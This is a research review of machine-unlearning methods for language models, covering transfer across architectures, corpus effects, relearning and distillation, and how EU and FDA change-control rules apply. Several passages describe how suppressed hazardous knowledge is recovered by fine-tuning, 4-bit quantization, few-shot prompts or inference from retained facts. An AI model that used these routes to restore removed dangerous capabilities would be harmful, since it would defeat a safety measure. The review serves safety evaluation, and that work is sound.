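| Qwen 3.5 2B | 6 of 24 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

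If *v̂* is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 rotate the activation by about 11, 27 and 45 degrees. Qwen therefore needed a much larger rotation than Llama, even though the formula corrects for activation length. Turani and colleagues suggest that differences in activation scale between training recipes explain this, but their length correction should have removed at least part of that effect.

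Turani and colleagues' calibration procedure carried over to Qwen, but even after recalibration the Qwen models forgot less than the Llama and Gemma models. An acceptance criterion that required a forgetting score of at least 0.50 would pass all the Llama and Gemma models and fail both Qwen models. The outcome would be the same for forgetting 5% of the authors. Turani and colleagues note that a wider range of strengths might improve the Qwen results, since forgetting was still increasing with strength.

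General ability carried over much better. It stayed close to its original level in all three families because the gate doesn't act on unrelated questions and uses a separate encoder that doesn't change with the model. When the researchers removed the gate and treated every input alike, general ability in Llama 3.2 1B fell to zero.

Comparisons of other methods in the same study need more care because some training runs were longer than others. UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own output scores, had a forgetting score of 0.48 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.49 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.08 on Llama 3.2 3B. It trained for ten passes over the data on the 1B and 8B models and for five on the 3B model. A variant of NPO with the same difference in passes scored 0.43 on the 1B model, 0.35 on the 8B model and 0.15 on the 3B model. The shorter training probably explains much of the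 gap, so a developer who compares models should first check that the runs were equally long.

### One tuning procedure on three models

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) gives the best evidence that a weight-editing method can work across architectures. It tests two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and one mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The unlearning targets were hazardous biology and cybersecurity, facts about famous people, and the tendencies to flatter users and to give harmful answers about animals. The models acquired all of these in their original training, so the planted-fact problem that Deeb and Roger found doesn't arise.

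RepSelect builds on the observation that a model's activations on the forget set vary most along directions the model also uses for ordinary text. Editing those directions damages general ability, and fine-tuning easily reverses the edit because it changes the same directions. In Llama, the other unlearning methods put 33–41% of the analysed part of their updates into the 50 strongest directions, compared with about 6% for RepSelect. In Qwen, the figures were 50–62% and about 4%.

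To avoid these directions, RepSelect finds the *k* strongest ones, *vᵢ*, with strengths λᵢ, and shrinks the component of each activation *a* along them before computing the update:

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i$$

RepSelect removes 90% of the component along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the *k*, and none of the component along the weakest. It applies the same reduction to the gradients that flow back through each layer.

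Sondej and colleagues gave every method 30 trials to find good settings for each model and target, and stopped each run once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed by a fixed amount. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on related harmful material and measured the probability of the target answers. RepSelect reduced that probability more than the best of five other methods in all 15 combinations of model and target, by a factor of 4 to 40. This is good evidence that the idea behind the method isn't tied to one architecture.

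The settings carried over less well. The number of directions, *k* = 512, stayed the same for all three models, and values from 128 to 1,024 worked about as well. But the mixture-of-experts weights needed steps 30 to 100 times larger than the dense weights did, possibly because each expert processes only some of the tokens and so receives a weaker training signal. If a dense model used a step size of 0.05, a mixture-of-experts model might need one between 1.5 and 5, and reusing 0.05 would probably leave most of the knowledge in place.

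The size of the benefit also varied between families. After unlearning and fine-tuning, the typical per-token probability of correct answers about hazardous biology was 0.033 in Llama, down from 0.160 in the original model, and 0.034 in Qwen, down from 0.067. The probability therefore fell by about four-fifths in Llama and by half in Qwen. Both models would meet a fixed limit of 0.035, but only Llama would meet a required reduction of 70%. The fixed limit is also imperfect because each family divides text into tokens differently, so per-token probabilities aren't strictly comparable between them.

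RMU's results differed far more between the two dense families when the target was harmful answers about animals. When Sondej and colleagues tuned RMU to prevent them, the probability of such answers fell to 0.004 in Llama and 0.008 in Qwen, so both models seemed to have lost the tendency. The researchers then placed five examples of harmful answers before each question. The probability rose to 0.178 in Llama, almost as high as the original model's 0.200 under the same attack, but only to 0.009 in Qwen, compared with 0.144 for the original.

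This comparison used only five tuning trials, so the result may partly reflect luck. But RMU also worked better on Qwen with settings from the longer search: before any attack, it reduced the probability from 0.128 to 0.034 in Qwen but only from 0.156 to 0.135 in Llama. For hazardous biology, the models did not differ in this way because RMU had almost no effect on either within the permitted disruption. Whether the families differ can therefore depend on the target.

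### Which settings depend on the architecture?

Specifying a layer as a fraction of the network's depth is a better starting point than using a fixed layer number, but a developer still has to check the choice. In the GUARD-IT study, the standard settings for RMU used layer 7 in all three Llama models, which is 44% of the way through the smallest and 22% through the largest. RMU made none of them forget much, though the fixed layer may not be the reason. A wider search on Llama 3.1 8B raised GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and general ability from 0.58 to 0.64, but it varied other settings as well as the layer. Turani and colleagues searched for the layer again for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that the choice mattered more than for the fictitious authors.

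Strengths and step sizes also need a new search for each architecture, and the time this takes depends on the method. GUARD-IT requires no training, so testing each combination of layer and strength takes one evaluation, and a whole search takes minutes. In the RepSelect study, a 30-trial search took 1.4 to 21.6 hours on a single GPU, with a median of 4.7 hours, for models with up to 16 billion parameters. A pipeline can specify how to search, including the range, number of trials and limit on damage. The range should be wide enough that the best value doesn't fall at its edge. In that study, the search covered step sizes from 0.005 to 0.5 for dense models but had to cover 0.5 to 50 for mixture-of-experts models.

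A dense model has no router, so a pipeline validated only on dense models includes no method for treating one and no evidence of how unlearning affects it. The developer has to decide how to treat the router, add that step to the method, and add a forced-expert test to the acceptance tests. The test needs a copy of the original router or a record of its choices, so the developer has to save one of these before unlearning starts. The available evidence is also limited to fairly small models. Zhuang and colleagues left out DeepSeek-R1 for lack of computing power, and the largest model Zhu and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters.

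The test questions, the relearning procedure and the limit on accuracy for multiple-choice questions don't refer to layers or experts, so the developer can use them on any model that takes text as input. The developer can also keep the text of the forget and retain sets, but it may no longer represent what the model has learned. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in training data as well as design, and none of these experiments compared different architectures trained on the same text, so some apparent effects of architecture may come from the data.

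## What happens when the training data changes?

A new training corpus can make unlearning harder or easier even if the model's size and architecture stay the same. The corpus may repeat the target knowledge more often, phrase it differently, or add other facts that let a user infer it. Training after unlearning can also bring back knowledge that the model seemed to have lost.

### How often the corpus repeats a fact

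In their biography experiment, Krishnan and colleagues also varied how often people appeared in the training data. One group, the frequent group, appeared in ten times as many biographies as another group of the same size. By the end of training, the models answered questions about both groups similarly well. Unlearning the employers then lowered the score on direct questions below 20% for both. But when the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, completed biographies, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent group. Models of all four sizes retained more about the frequent group, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO.

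The researchers built each extra biography from newly chosen sentences, so people who appeared more often were also described in more varied wording. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

Their second test used real facts and OLMo-7B. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training corpus. They sorted three collections of facts by this count and unlearned either the rare facts or the common ones, using the facts in between as the retain set.

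| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Books and authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly than the common ones. In some runs it could still answer reworded questions about the common facts. In others it failed those questions but still classified the correct answer as true, with a score of at least 99%.

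These counts don't give developers a safe limit, such as 30,000 mentions, below which any fact will be easy to remove. The comparison between rare and common facts holds only for facts of the same kind. Aruba and its capital Oranjestad occur together 44,341 times, which puts them in the rare group of capitals, while the median pair in the *common* group of books and authors occurs only 21,362 times. The counts also include passages that mention China and Beijing without saying that Beijing is China's capital.

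### Popular facts and damage to other knowledge

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb, a benchmark that doesn't require access to the training corpus. It contains 11,600 questions about real subjects and uses each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a substitute for its frequency in the corpus. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the questions, then unlearned either the 10% whose subjects had the fewest page views or the 10% whose subjects had the most. The table gives the results for the 8B model. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, with 1 meaning all of it.

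| Method | Rare facts left | Retained facts kept | Popular facts left | Retained facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, but their results differed by method. Gradient difference and RMU left more of the popular facts in place, while gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. Gradient ascent and NPO also did more damage to the facts the model should have kept.

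The two groups can be compared by dividing the fall in the target score by the fall in the retained score. For NPO, this ratio is 3.9 for rare facts and 3.7 for popular ones, which is hardly a difference. For gradient ascent, it is 2.8 for rare facts and 1.4 for popular ones, so removing popular facts lowered the retained score more relative to the target score. These ratios are only rough, because damage may grow faster as an edit gets stronger, and the edits to popular facts went further.

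The outcome also depended on the model. On Gemma 7B, gradient ascent reduced the score for rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but the score for popular facts only fell from 0.91 to 0.85, and unlearning the popular facts didn't harm the retained ones. So a developer whose new corpus mentions the target more often can't predict whether the old settings will remove too little or destroy too much.

The researchers also report that the gap between popular and rare facts grows with model size. However, only the 8B model allows a useful comparison, because the 1B and 3B models had barely learned the rare facts, scoring only 0.16 and 0.21 on them even after fine-tuning. But before fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.05 on the least popular, so it must have learned nearly all the rare facts during fine-tuning, which may by itself make them easier to remove. All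 the runs also used a single random seed.

When the researchers unlearned the rarest 15% with gradient ascent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the target score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. At the same rate, unlearning the most popular 15% halved the target score. Doubling the rate destroyed almost everything in both cases, including the retained facts. A learning rate tuned on an old corpus where the target was rare could therefore give a very different result on a new corpus where the target is common.

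### How the corpus words and groups its facts

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned several models, including Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, on facts about invented people. They kept the facts the same and changed only the text that stated them. They then used two methods to unlearn some of the facts. One was gradient ascent. The other trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in the weights.

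Each method was run at many strengths, and how much the model forgot was plotted against how much it kept. An area under the curve of 0.5 means that the model lost the facts it was meant to forget at the same rate as the facts it was meant to keep. Higher values are better.

Unlearning worked less well when the training text stated each target fact in three ways instead of one, but better when it stated each *retained* fact in three ways. It also worked better when both kinds of fact had three versions than when both had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases lead the model to store facts in a more structured way, so that an edit can change one without affecting the others, but they leave the mechanism to later work. Using three paraphrases also added more text about each fact to the training set, so repetition and variety changed together here too.

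A developer can therefore tell little about how hard unlearning will be from a count of target material without a matching count of retained material. Unlearning will probably get harder if a new corpus adds many reworded documents about the target topic alone, but it could get easier if the corpus adds reworded documents on every topic.

The grouping of facts in the training text had a larger effect. For example, a developer might have to remove the marriage of Richard Perry, one of the invented people, but keep his job as an airline pilot. When the models had learned a person's facts from a single flowing paragraph, almost every combination of model and method scored close to 0.5, so the methods could hardly remove one fact without losing the others. When each fact had its own training text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. Removing everything in a paragraph was easier than removing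 one fact from it, and removing one fact was easier if the paragraph gave each fact its own sentence.

Two corpora can therefore contain the same facts and still give different unlearning results. If a developer replaces a database of short entries with encyclopaedia articles, the old pipeline may no longer be able to separate what it must remove from what it must keep. This evidence comes entirely from fine-tuned models, since pretraining on a large controlled corpus would have been too expensive. The researchers expect similar effects in pretraining but have not tested for them.

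### When retained facts reveal the removed one

A fact that a model can no longer state may still follow from facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Weasley family from the Harry Potter books. Suppose unlearning has made a model forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings. If the model can still name Arthur as the father of each, a user can ask for both fathers and infer that the two are siblings. The same inference works through their mother, Molly.

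Each of these routes is a path of linked facts. It works only if the model still holds every link, so the strength of a path P is the model's confidence *u* in its weakest fact *t*:

$$C(P)=\min_{t\in P}u(t)$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.90 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.70 that she is Ginny's. The path through Arthur then has a strength of 0.90 and the path through Molly a strength of 0.70. To block both, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each. Removing all four would destroy more knowledge than necessary. If the penalty for removing a fact equals the model's confidence in it, the total penalty for all four is 3.45. The set that blocks both paths with the lowest total penalty, called a minimum cut, consists of the two facts about Ginny's parents, with a penalty of 1.60.

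Suppose the developer trains a new model on more text about the family, and it learns that Fred is a brother of both Ron and Ginny. This creates a third path to the target, so the old forget set, with the sibling fact and the two facts about Ginny's parents, no longer blocks every path, even though the target hasn't changed.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), Wei, Niu and colleagues measured how much such links matter for real facts. They unlearned 200 facts from each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then tested each model on related facts that could form a path of up to three links, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A second language model rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly these facts implied the removed one. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating, so 1 means complete success and 0 means no effect.

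In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the researchers tested the removed fact with related facts than when they tested it alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages are falls from very small scores. For example, training Llama on random labels scored 0.027 on the fact alone and 0.007 with related facts, a 74% fall, but the method had removed hardly anything to begin with. NPO gives a more useful comparison. In one of its better runs on Llama, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while about 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. The gap was often smaller when unlearning had damaged so many neighbouring facts that little support for the removed fact remained.

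One of their examples concerns Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer had high confidence that B+H Architects had created the complex. But it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the complex as its owner. The evaluator inferred the removed fact from these two links.

That inference is plausible but not certain, since a building's owner could have hired another architect. The evaluator was also shown the removed fact and only had to judge whether the other facts supported it. Someone who doesn't know the answer would have to pick it out from many possibilities, so the scores may overstate what such a person could recover. The scores could also understate it, because the researchers looked only for links suggested by a public knowledge base. The ratings seem reasonable, as they correlated strongly with those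 of three PhD students on 50 examples.

### Removing the support as well

Wang and colleagues turned the minimum cut into an unlearning method that works with any of the usual forget losses. The method first searches the model for paths that lead to the target fact. The search uses both the model's answers and names decoded from its internal activations, because the answers may omit links that the model has stored. A language model then discards paths that don't imply the target. The method then finds the minimum cut and adds the facts in it to the forget set.

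The method was tested on Qwen3.5-27B with 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, and compared with unlearning only the targets and with unlearning every supporting fact that had been found. Effectiveness here measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths. "Neighbours kept" is the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Method | Effectiveness: target only | All support | Minimum cut | Neighbours kept: target only | All support | Minimum cut |
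|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The minimum cut produced most of the extra forgetting and did less damage than removing all the support, but it always damaged more neighbouring facts than unlearning the target alone. NPO with a retain set gave the best balance. On the second model, Gemma 4 31B, removing all the support with gradient ascent reduced a reasoning score from 0.81 to zero, while the minimum cut left it at 0.70.

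A cut can only block paths that the search has found. On Qwen, the search found at least one valid path for 96 of the 100 targets, and 2,618 paths in total. A separate search of a graph built from the books found 3,197. Average effectiveness fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search covered the additional targets less completely. Because the score depends on the model's answers to questions, a relearning test is still needed to tell whether the links are gone or only suppressed.

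This approach seems better suited to private facts than to dangerous skills. The facts behind a hazardous procedure may be ordinary textbook science, which the developer wants the model to keep. A user could also look up a missing fact in a textbook and supply it in the prompt. If a target follows from facts that the model must retain, no choice of forget set can make it unrecoverable, and the developer should say so in the acceptance criteria.

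### Training that follows unlearning

Developers often continue training a model after unlearning something from it. They may teach it to follow instructions, update it with recent text or let customers fine-tune it. Whether the evidence of unlearning still holds depends partly on this later data, even if the data contains nothing about the target.

The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used a variety of methods to make models unlearn particular training images, after which accuracy on those images was around 50%. They then trained the models further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, although the further training included none of them.

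The researchers checked whether this happened because the extra training made the models better at classifying images in general. They gave the same training to a control model, which had been trained from scratch without the forgotten images, and its accuracy on those images stayed at 50%. The unlearned models must therefore have kept information about the images that the control never had.

The same study also found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted how well a model resisted recovery, as did whether models at points on a straight line between the two still performed well. If unlearning leaves the weights close to their original values, ordinary training may easily move them back.

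For language models, it is natural to expect that later text about the same topic poses the greatest risk. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the text can matter more. They used a Llama-2 7B model trained on TOFU and made it forget ten of the fictitious authors. The test asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date. They then compared two kinds of harmless further training:

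- **The same authors in a different form.** The questions asked, for example, where a named author was born. They contained the very names that the model was supposed to have forgotten.
- **Different authors in the same form.** The questions asked for the full names of authors whom the model was allowed to remember.

The second kind consistently brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison using gradient ascent, the first kind brought back none.

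Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words the unlearning had suppressed. The answers all followed a pattern such as "The full name of the author is ...", followed by the name. They compared the model's average loss on the words of the pattern with its loss on the name:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{pattern}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the repeated pattern more than the name. Later training on other authors restored the pattern, and the name came back with it.

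The researchers then paraphrased the forget set so that its questions varied in form. The ratio settled near 1, and after enough unlearning, the same further training did not bring the names back. The average score on retained facts also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, because the model needed fewer unlearning steps. A varied forget set is therefore probably worth the modest extra work, though switching to one changes the pipeline.

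TOFU is an extreme case because its questions and answers are so uniform. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier benchmark that had found topic to be the main cause of recovery. In that benchmark, the on-topic training sets were sometimes larger, so models received more training on them. With equal amounts of training, much of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text led to about as much recovery as text about the books. Form may explain some of this, but the sets differed little in form, so the evidence is weaker than on TOFU. A developer shouldn't assume that later training is safe because it avoids the target topic.

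### Distilling the model after unlearning

Further training doesn't always undo unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a randomly initialised student model to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned teacher model, a process known as distillation. The student learned the teacher's behaviour but resisted relearning much better than the teacher did.

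Another of their experiments suggests that the starting weights explain this. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never learned it. The trained model behaved like the clean one, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. A model that starts with the knowledge can keep it while its outputs change, whereas a model that starts with random weights can learn only what is conveyed by the outputs it imitates. This fits the finding in image classifiers that distance from the original weights predicts resistance to relearning.

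Full distillation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried a partial version. They added noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trained that copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the method matched the robustness of retraining with perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute.

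However, distillation can't make up for incomplete unlearning in the teacher. If the teacher can still complete sentences that contain the target facts, as in the biography experiment, the student could learn the facts from those completions. It could also learn retained facts that let a user infer the target. The developer should therefore test the teacher for residual knowledge before distillation, and then test the student as a new model, because its training data and weights are both different.

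### What to record about each corpus

A developer can't tell how far a new corpus departs from the validated range unless there is a record of the old one. The experiments suggest what it should contain, starting with how often the model saw the target material. Because training may repeat some sources, the useful number is exposures rather than documents. If source *d* mentions a fact *c* times and the model reads that source *r* times, then

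$$\text{exposures}=\sum_d c_d\,r_d$$

For example, if a model is trained once on web text containing 2,000 mentions and four times on a curated collection containing 300, the total is 3,200 exposures. The developer should also record the size of the whole corpus, because nobody has established whether the number of exposures or their share of the text matters more. For another company's model, the developer may have to substitute a measure such as page views for the exposure count, and should note this in the record.

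The counts are most useful if the acceptance tests report rare and common facts separately. Suppose 90% of the test facts are rare and the model still answers 5% of them, while the other 10% are common and it still answers 60%. The average is 10.5%, which could pass a 15% limit even though the model kept most of the common facts. The average would also make the same pipeline seem worse on a new corpus just because more of the facts had become common.

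The record should also describe the forms in which the target appears. A sample of a few hundred passages would show whether target facts appear separately or mixed with facts to retain, and how varied the wording is. The developer should describe a sample of retained material in the same way, since its wording also affected the results. Comparing both samples with the forget set would show whether, for example, the forget set consists of research papers while the new corpus covers the same material in forum discussions.

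Supporting facts are harder to list. For a small set of private facts, the developer can search for paths as Wang and colleagues did, which took about 80 seconds per target. For a broad field such as virology, the developer can't make a complete list, but can still record which neighbouring subjects the corpus covers, which of these the model must keep, and a sample of targets that follow from them. Repeating the search for that sample on each new model would reveal paths that the old forget set doesn't block.

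Finally, the record should list all training planned after unlearning, including its topics and formats, and state which step came last before the acceptance tests. If the developer adds instruction tuning after the tests, the tested model is not the one people will use. When customers can fine-tune the model, the developer can't know their data in advance and has to test with substitutes. These should include ordinary retained data, text on neighbouring topics, and text on unrelated topics in the same format as the forget set. Where possible, the developer should also give the same training to a small model that was never trained on the target, to separate recovered knowledge from general improvement.

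## What do current AI rules say about re-testing a changed model?

A developer with a good record of its training data can see how a new model differs from the validated one, but existing rules may not require new tests. Regulators and AI companies wrote their rules for changed models to address problems other than unlearning, mostly changes that make a model more capable or give it a new use.

Unlearning can fail even when a model's general capability hasn't increased. In the Harry Potter experiment, rounding a model's weights to 4 bits brought back most of the text that SimNPO had suppressed, although rounding doesn't improve a model's abilities. A new corpus that repeats the target knowledge more often could also make the old unlearning settings ineffective without raising general capability. The useful test of each rule is therefore whether it would require re-testing after a change that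 breaks unlearning but leaves general capability unchanged.

### Medical devices with a plan for change

The most developed scheme covers medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its software on scans from more hospitals would normally need a new application for each significant update. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (finalized August 2025) lets the manufacturer describe such updates in its original application. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. These plans resemble the advance protocols for drug manufacturing in ICH Q12.

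A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose an unlearning developer wrote one for a model that it retrains on fresh text twice a year. The description would keep the size and architecture fixed and might cap the number of exposures to the target material. The protocol would contain the tuning rule, the relearning test and the thresholds. The impact assessment would describe risks, such as the new text adding supporting facts that the forget set doesn't cover, and how the tests would detect them.

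According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and changes outside an authorised plan still need FDA review. In the example, a switch to a mixture-of-experts model would fall outside the plan. The line isn't always so clear, and the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

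This scheme handles the test case fairly well, because a change has to fit the plan's description whether or not it makes the software more capable. If the plan didn't list a 4-bit version, the developer couldn't use the plan to release one. But somebody still has to recognise the rounding as a significant change, and an engineer who thinks of it as a way to save memory may never look at the plan. The scheme also relies on a reviewer who examines the protocol beforehand, and unlearning developers have no such reviewer.

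### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess whether it conforms to the Act before selling it, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

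For systems that keep learning while in use, changes that the provider determined in advance don't count as substantial. The technical documentation must describe those changes and how the system will stay compliant. This is similar to the FDA's plan, but the provider often carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outsider may not check whether the planned tests are strict enough.

The definition doesn't require a gain in capability. If a provider relied on unlearning to meet the Act's requirements, a change that undid the unlearning could affect compliance and so count as substantial. However, the rule applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose language model isn't high-risk merely because it contains dangerous knowledge.

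The rule also does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. Compliance is therefore due in late 2027 or 2028. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the Act, was still working on guidelines about substantial modification in June 2026.

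### When a changed language model gets a new provider

General-purpose models, including large language models, come under a separate part of the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run, and count everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Pretraining a dense 70-billion-parameter model from scratch therefore creates a new model, but unlearning data from an existing model or rounding its weights to 4 bits does not.

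This is a reasonable way to decide who must keep which documents up to date, and providers of the most advanced models must also keep assessing risks throughout the model's lifecycle. But it is a poor guide to when evidence about unlearning is no longer valid, because the same model can hold very different amounts of recoverable knowledge at different points in that lifecycle. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the steps that make it hard to separate one model from the next, yet a distilled student model needs its own unlearning tests.

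The position changes when somebody else modifies the model. In principle, that company becomes the provider of the modified model if it causes a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. As a practical indicator, the guidelines use the compute spent on the modification:

$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

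The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute in a larger model. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present.

The threshold is far too high to cover an attack on unlearning. If the original model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, further training of the whole network would have to use more than 1 trillion tokens to reach it. Undoing the pretraining filter in O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model took at most 305 million tokens, less than a three-thousandth of that. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations for models outside the systemic-risk class. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this is still about 700 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters.

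The threshold is only indicative, so one could argue that the rule covers a small fine-tuning run that restores knowledge of how to make a pathogen, since this might well change the systemic risk significantly. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and gives the one-third test as the condition. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless customer data would have little reason to think the rule applied to it. The guidelines' discussion of modification doesn't mention unlearning.

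A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but the guidelines don't accept existing or planned safety measures as a reason. The provider has to count them as part of managing the risk. This affects developers who hope that unlearning will spare them the stricter duties. The rule seems right for unlearning, because the removed knowledge has often turned out to be recoverable.

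### What the Code of Practice requires after a change

A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts whom the Commission appointed, spells out the Act's duties for systemic-risk models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, contains the closest thing to a change-control system for language models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and one with 8 billion after about 208 trillion. Many models to which developers might want to apply unlearning therefore fall outside the Code.

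Developers who sign the Code carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access and similar measures. The choice matters for unlearning because a trigger at every doubling of training compute wouldn't prompt a test of a 4-bit version, while a trigger at every new stage before release would.

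Each developer also submits a Model Report to the AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, it must update the report and repeat the full assessment. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish both before releasing the changed version. The grounds include incidents, new uses, better evaluation methods and material changes in capabilities through further training. A stronger relearning attack could therefore require a new assessment of a model that nobody has altered, a case the other rules largely do not cover.

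A developer may have no grounds for doubt until it runs the test that the rule is supposed to trigger. If a 4-bit version answers ordinary questions just as the original did, the justification looks intact. The Code partly addresses this problem by also requiring the report to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A developer could list lower numerical precision, a new corpus with more exposures to the target, or customer fine-tuning. Any of these would then require an update, even if no one had shown that the unlearning had failed.

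The Code doesn't mention unlearning either. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data and training a model to refuse requests, and unlearning would fit under its heading for other emerging measures. If the case for releasing a model depends on a safety measure, the Code requires tests of that measure under attack, such as fine-tuning attacks. The developer must also consider how likely the measure is to become less effective. For a model whose release depends on unlearning, this in effect requires something like a relearning test, though the Code sets no threshold for passing it.

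### Relying on a model that has already passed

The Code has a provision for carrying evidence from one model to another. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* with regard to a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons. The reference model must meet these conditions:

- It has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or it was on the market before the chapter's publication.
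- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities and safety measures. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for others where the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
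- It scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general capability and of capability specific to the risk. The developer can disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to arrange testing by independent outside evaluators, give such evaluators free access after release, or produce the regular six-monthly report. It must still do its own evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped.

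The provision is almost useless to a developer moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger model will normally score higher on general benchmarks and so fail the second condition, even if the pipeline has removed the target knowledge completely. This caution fits the mixed evidence on scale, but it means that the one existing rule for reusing evidence excludes the change developers make most often.

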